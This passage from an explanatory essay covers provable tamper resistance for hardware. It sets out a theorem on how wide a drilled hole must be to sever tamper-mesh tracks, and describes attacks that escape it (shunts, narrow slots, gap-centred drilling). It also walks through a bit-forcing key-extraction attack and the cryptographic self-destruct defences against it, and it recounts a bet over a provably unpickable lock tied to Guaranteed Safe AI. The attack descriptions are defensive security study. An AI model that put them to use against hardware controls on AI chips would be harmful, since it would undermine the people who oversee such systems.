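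Omohundro answers that a proof does not have to simulate everything. One can prove that the total energy of a weight bouncing on a spring stays constant without calculating the weight's position at any moment. That constant energy limits how far the weight will ever move. A comparable shortcut for a tamper sensor would be a feature of an attack that matters whatever else the attacker does, and the simplest candidate is the width of a hole.

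The sensor determines whether such a shortcut exists. A mesh of regular tracks has one, but radio waves reflecting around the inside of a server probably do not, because a needle's effect depends on where it enters and what is nearby. This supports Omohundro's view that designers should choose designs they can verify.

### A theorem about tracks and holes

Suppose a flat layer has straight, parallel tracks of width w, separated by gaps of width g. An alarm sounds if any track stops conducting from end to end. Someone drills a round hole of diameter d straight through the layer.

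**Theorem.** If d is at least 2w + g, the hole severs at least one track, wherever the attacker drills.

Let L be the position of the hole's left edge, measured from left to right across the tracks. A new track begins every w + g, so some track begins at L or less than w + g to the right of it. That track is w wide, so it ends less than 2w + g to the right of L. The hole is at least 2w + g wide, so along the line through its centre it removes the track's whole width, and the track no longer conducts.

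Two adjacent tracks of width w, separated by a gap g, span 2w + g, so a hole narrower than that is not guaranteed to sever either one. An attacker with a slightly narrower drill can place the hole's left edge just inside the first track and its right edge just short of the second track's far edge, leaving a sliver of each that still conducts. A hole narrower than g can pass between the tracks without touching either.

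With tracks and gaps of 0.1 millimetres, like those in the cover that Immler and colleagues tested, the results are:

| Diameter of the hole | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 mm | It cannot sever a track, and can miss them all |
| From 0.1 mm to just under 0.3 mm | It depends where the attacker drills |
| 0.3 mm or more | It always severs at least one track |

The middle row shows why a proof has to consider the worst position for a hole. A 0.2-millimetre hole in a random place severs a track half the time, so ten random holes would all escape detection only about once in a thousand attempts. But an attacker who can see the tracks, as Immler's team could with an X-ray scanner, would drill at the centre of a gap, where the hole would cut halfway into the track on each side and sever neither, however many times the attacker repeated it.

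A proof assistant could easily check this theorem, which is as certain as any other in geometry. It covers part of the first statement in the three-part claim, that every attack in the class trips a sensor, where the class is round holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide. It does not cover several other kinds of attack.

An attacker can connect a shunt around the planned hole before drilling, as with the wire loops of IBM's µABYSS prototype. The hole still severs the track, as the theorem requires, but current flows through the shunt and the alarm does not go off. To rule this out, the designer needs evidence, such as the failed attempts on the 4758, that nobody can expose and reconnect the tracks unnoticed.

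An attacker could also avoid drilling a round hole. A slot 0.09 millimetres wide and a centimetre long, running parallel to the tracks, fits inside a gap and severs nothing, though its area is far larger than that of a round hole of the same width. A tool that pushes the layer aside might stretch the tracks without breaking them. An attacker using X-rays or a radio receiver needs no hole. The designer can extend the theorem to some of these cases. For example, any opening large enough to contain a 0.3-millimetre circle also severs a track, whatever its shape, so drilling at an angle does not help.

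A manufactured unit may differ from its drawing. If the factory guarantees that no track is wider than 0.11 millimetres and no gap wider than 0.12, the same proof gives a limit of 0.34 millimetres. This is a sound overapproximation of the kind Ammann describes, and it works here because the calculation is so simple. But a single gap of 0.2 millimetres raises the limit at that spot to 0.4 millimetres, and only inspection can show that a unit has no such gap.

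The theorem also covers only what happens until the track breaks. It does not cover the alarm circuit, the eraser or the memory, which the other two statements address.

A geometric proof also cannot establish whether a 0.3-millimetre hole is small enough. IBM, its laboratory and NIST had to negotiate the acceptable hole size for the 4758.

### Cryptographic proofs that assume self-destruction

Cryptographers have proved theorems about tampering from the opposite direction, assuming that an attacker can change what is inside a device and asking what mathematics can still protect.

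Ordinary cryptographic proofs assume that an attacker can send messages to a device and see its replies, but has no direct access to its key. Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004), in *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, point out that this security can fail completely if the attacker can tamper with the key. They propose a framework for studying the problem and prove that, without help from the hardware, no method can protect a device against every possible change to its key.

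A simple attack shows why. The attacker can't read the key but can force any bit of it to 0, perhaps with a laser.

1. The attacker asks the device to sign a message and keeps the signature.
2. They force the first bit of the key to 0 and ask for the same signature again.
3. If the signature is unchanged, the bit was already 0. If it is different, the bit was 1, and the attacker sets it back.
4. They repeat this for each remaining bit.

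After 256 rounds they have a complete 256-bit key, although they never read a single memory cell.

Gennaro and colleagues add to the device the manufacturer's signature on the stored key, the manufacturer's public key for checking that signature, and the ability to self-destruct. Before each use, the device checks the signature and erases everything if the check fails.

In the example, each bit the attacker forces to 0 has an even chance of having been a 1. If it was, the stored key no longer matches its signature, and the device now destroys it. The attacker gets two attempts on average. The chance that the key survives all 256 is about one in 10^77, the same as the chance of guessing it outright.

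This works only if every device has its own key. If many devices shared one, the attacker could resume the attack on the next device from the point where the last one stopped. Each destroyed device would reveal one more bit that was a 1, so the attacker would learn the whole key after destroying about 128 devices.

The proof assumes that an attacker can change the secret memory but not read it, and can read the circuitry and the manufacturer's public key but not change them. It also assumes that self-destruction always works and that nobody can forge the manufacturer's signature. Under these assumptions, tampering with the key gives the attacker no useful advantage over someone who only uses the device normally.

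The signature check is a real gain because it is a tamper detector backed by a mathematical proof. It has no threshold or noise, and it works whether the attacker changed the key with a laser, a needle or a method nobody has invented yet. The proof covers only changes to one piece of data, a class of attack that mathematics can describe completely. It doesn't cover an attacker who drills in and reads the key, or one who rewrites the manufacturer's public key. The owner of an AI chip might do the latter, replacing the key that the chip uses to recognise genuine permissions.

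*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) removed the assumption that part of the circuit is out of the attacker's reach. It showed how to convert any circuit into a larger one that does the same job and checks itself as it runs. The attacker may change the values on wires anywhere in the new circuit, including the parts that do the checking. If the changes are serious, the circuit erases its memory, so the attacker learns essentially nothing beyond what the original circuit would reveal in normal use.

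They assume that an attacker can change only a limited number of wires in each clock cycle, but can continue for any number of cycles. The designer chooses the limit, and a higher one requires a bigger circuit. This assumption fits an attacker with a few probes on a running chip, but it fits a laboratory with an unpowered chip much less well, because the laboratory can cut any number of wires before the next clock cycle begins.

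Later work considered attackers who both tamper with a chip and learn something about its key through leakage, for example from its power use. *Cryptography with Tamperable and Leaky Memory* (2011) covers an attacker who tampers repeatedly but learns only a limited amount through leakage. The proofs for that case assume only that the device can self-destruct. An attacker who kept collecting leaked bits would eventually have the whole key, so a device that faces continual leakage must also keep changing its key.

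These proofs don't explain how to build a device that destroys itself reliably. They assume one exists, much as IBM's formal model assumed that tampering empties the memory. They still show engineers what a reliable eraser would make possible. With one, a chip can resist an unlimited variety of changes to its key, and Gennaro and colleagues proved that no chip can do so without an eraser or some similar addition.

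### The bet on an unpickable lock

In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper that named the approach was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way. By then, Hatfield-Dodds had already bet money on one demonstration.

The bet is about the provably unpickable lock that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in *Provably Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". The lock is a good test because it is small, has a clear purpose, and has no memory to erase or battery to run down.

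He offered to bet up to $10,000 of his own money at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was not predicting that such projects would happen, only that they should. A supporter who had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted and staked $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these outcomes:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no formally verified lock design, or the proof does not cover mechanical picking, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
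| By the end of 2027, someone picks the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts and failed | The supporter wins |
| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible has tried to pick one | Each gives half their stake to charity |

The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. A staff member of LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, agreed to judge any dispute, probably by following a majority vote of colleagues.

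The participants found it hardest to agree on what "pick" meant. One asked whether an unusual custom-built device would count, and suggested that a robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket should not. Another replied that any definition will have unforeseen gaps, and that finding a good one is much of the difficulty of the proof. They therefore left the judge to decide whether the proof's definition is adequate. Designers of a tamper sensor face the same problem when they define a class of attacks.

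A third participant asked about an electronic key that could adjust its own shape while feeling for pressure inside the lock. Omohundro replied with a way for the proof to cover a very wide class of attackers. Today's locks sense the key's shape and check it in the same place, so a lockpicker can feel how close each guess is. He would separate the two, so that the part within the attacker's reach contains no information about the correct key. If that worked, even a very clever pick could learn nothing about the key by feel, and the proof would not need to list the possible picks.

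At these odds, the supporter breaks even with a one in eleven (about 9 per cent) chance of winning. The supporter later estimated this chance at below 10 per cent, since no relevant project had begun. They did not concede because they were unsure how much AI tools alone might speed up the work.

The result may be weak evidence of whether such a lock is possible. If nobody tries to build one, Hatfield-Dodds wins, which would mainly show that the idea did not attract enough money or interest. A successful lock would be better evidence, since experts who knew the whole design would have failed to defeat it. But it would show only that a proof can work for a passive object against one kind of attack, and a tamper-responding chip also has to sense an intruder and act in time.

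The discussion contains no record of a settlement. As of early October 2026, less than three months remain for anyone to produce the verified design and three working locks that would win the bet for the supporter.
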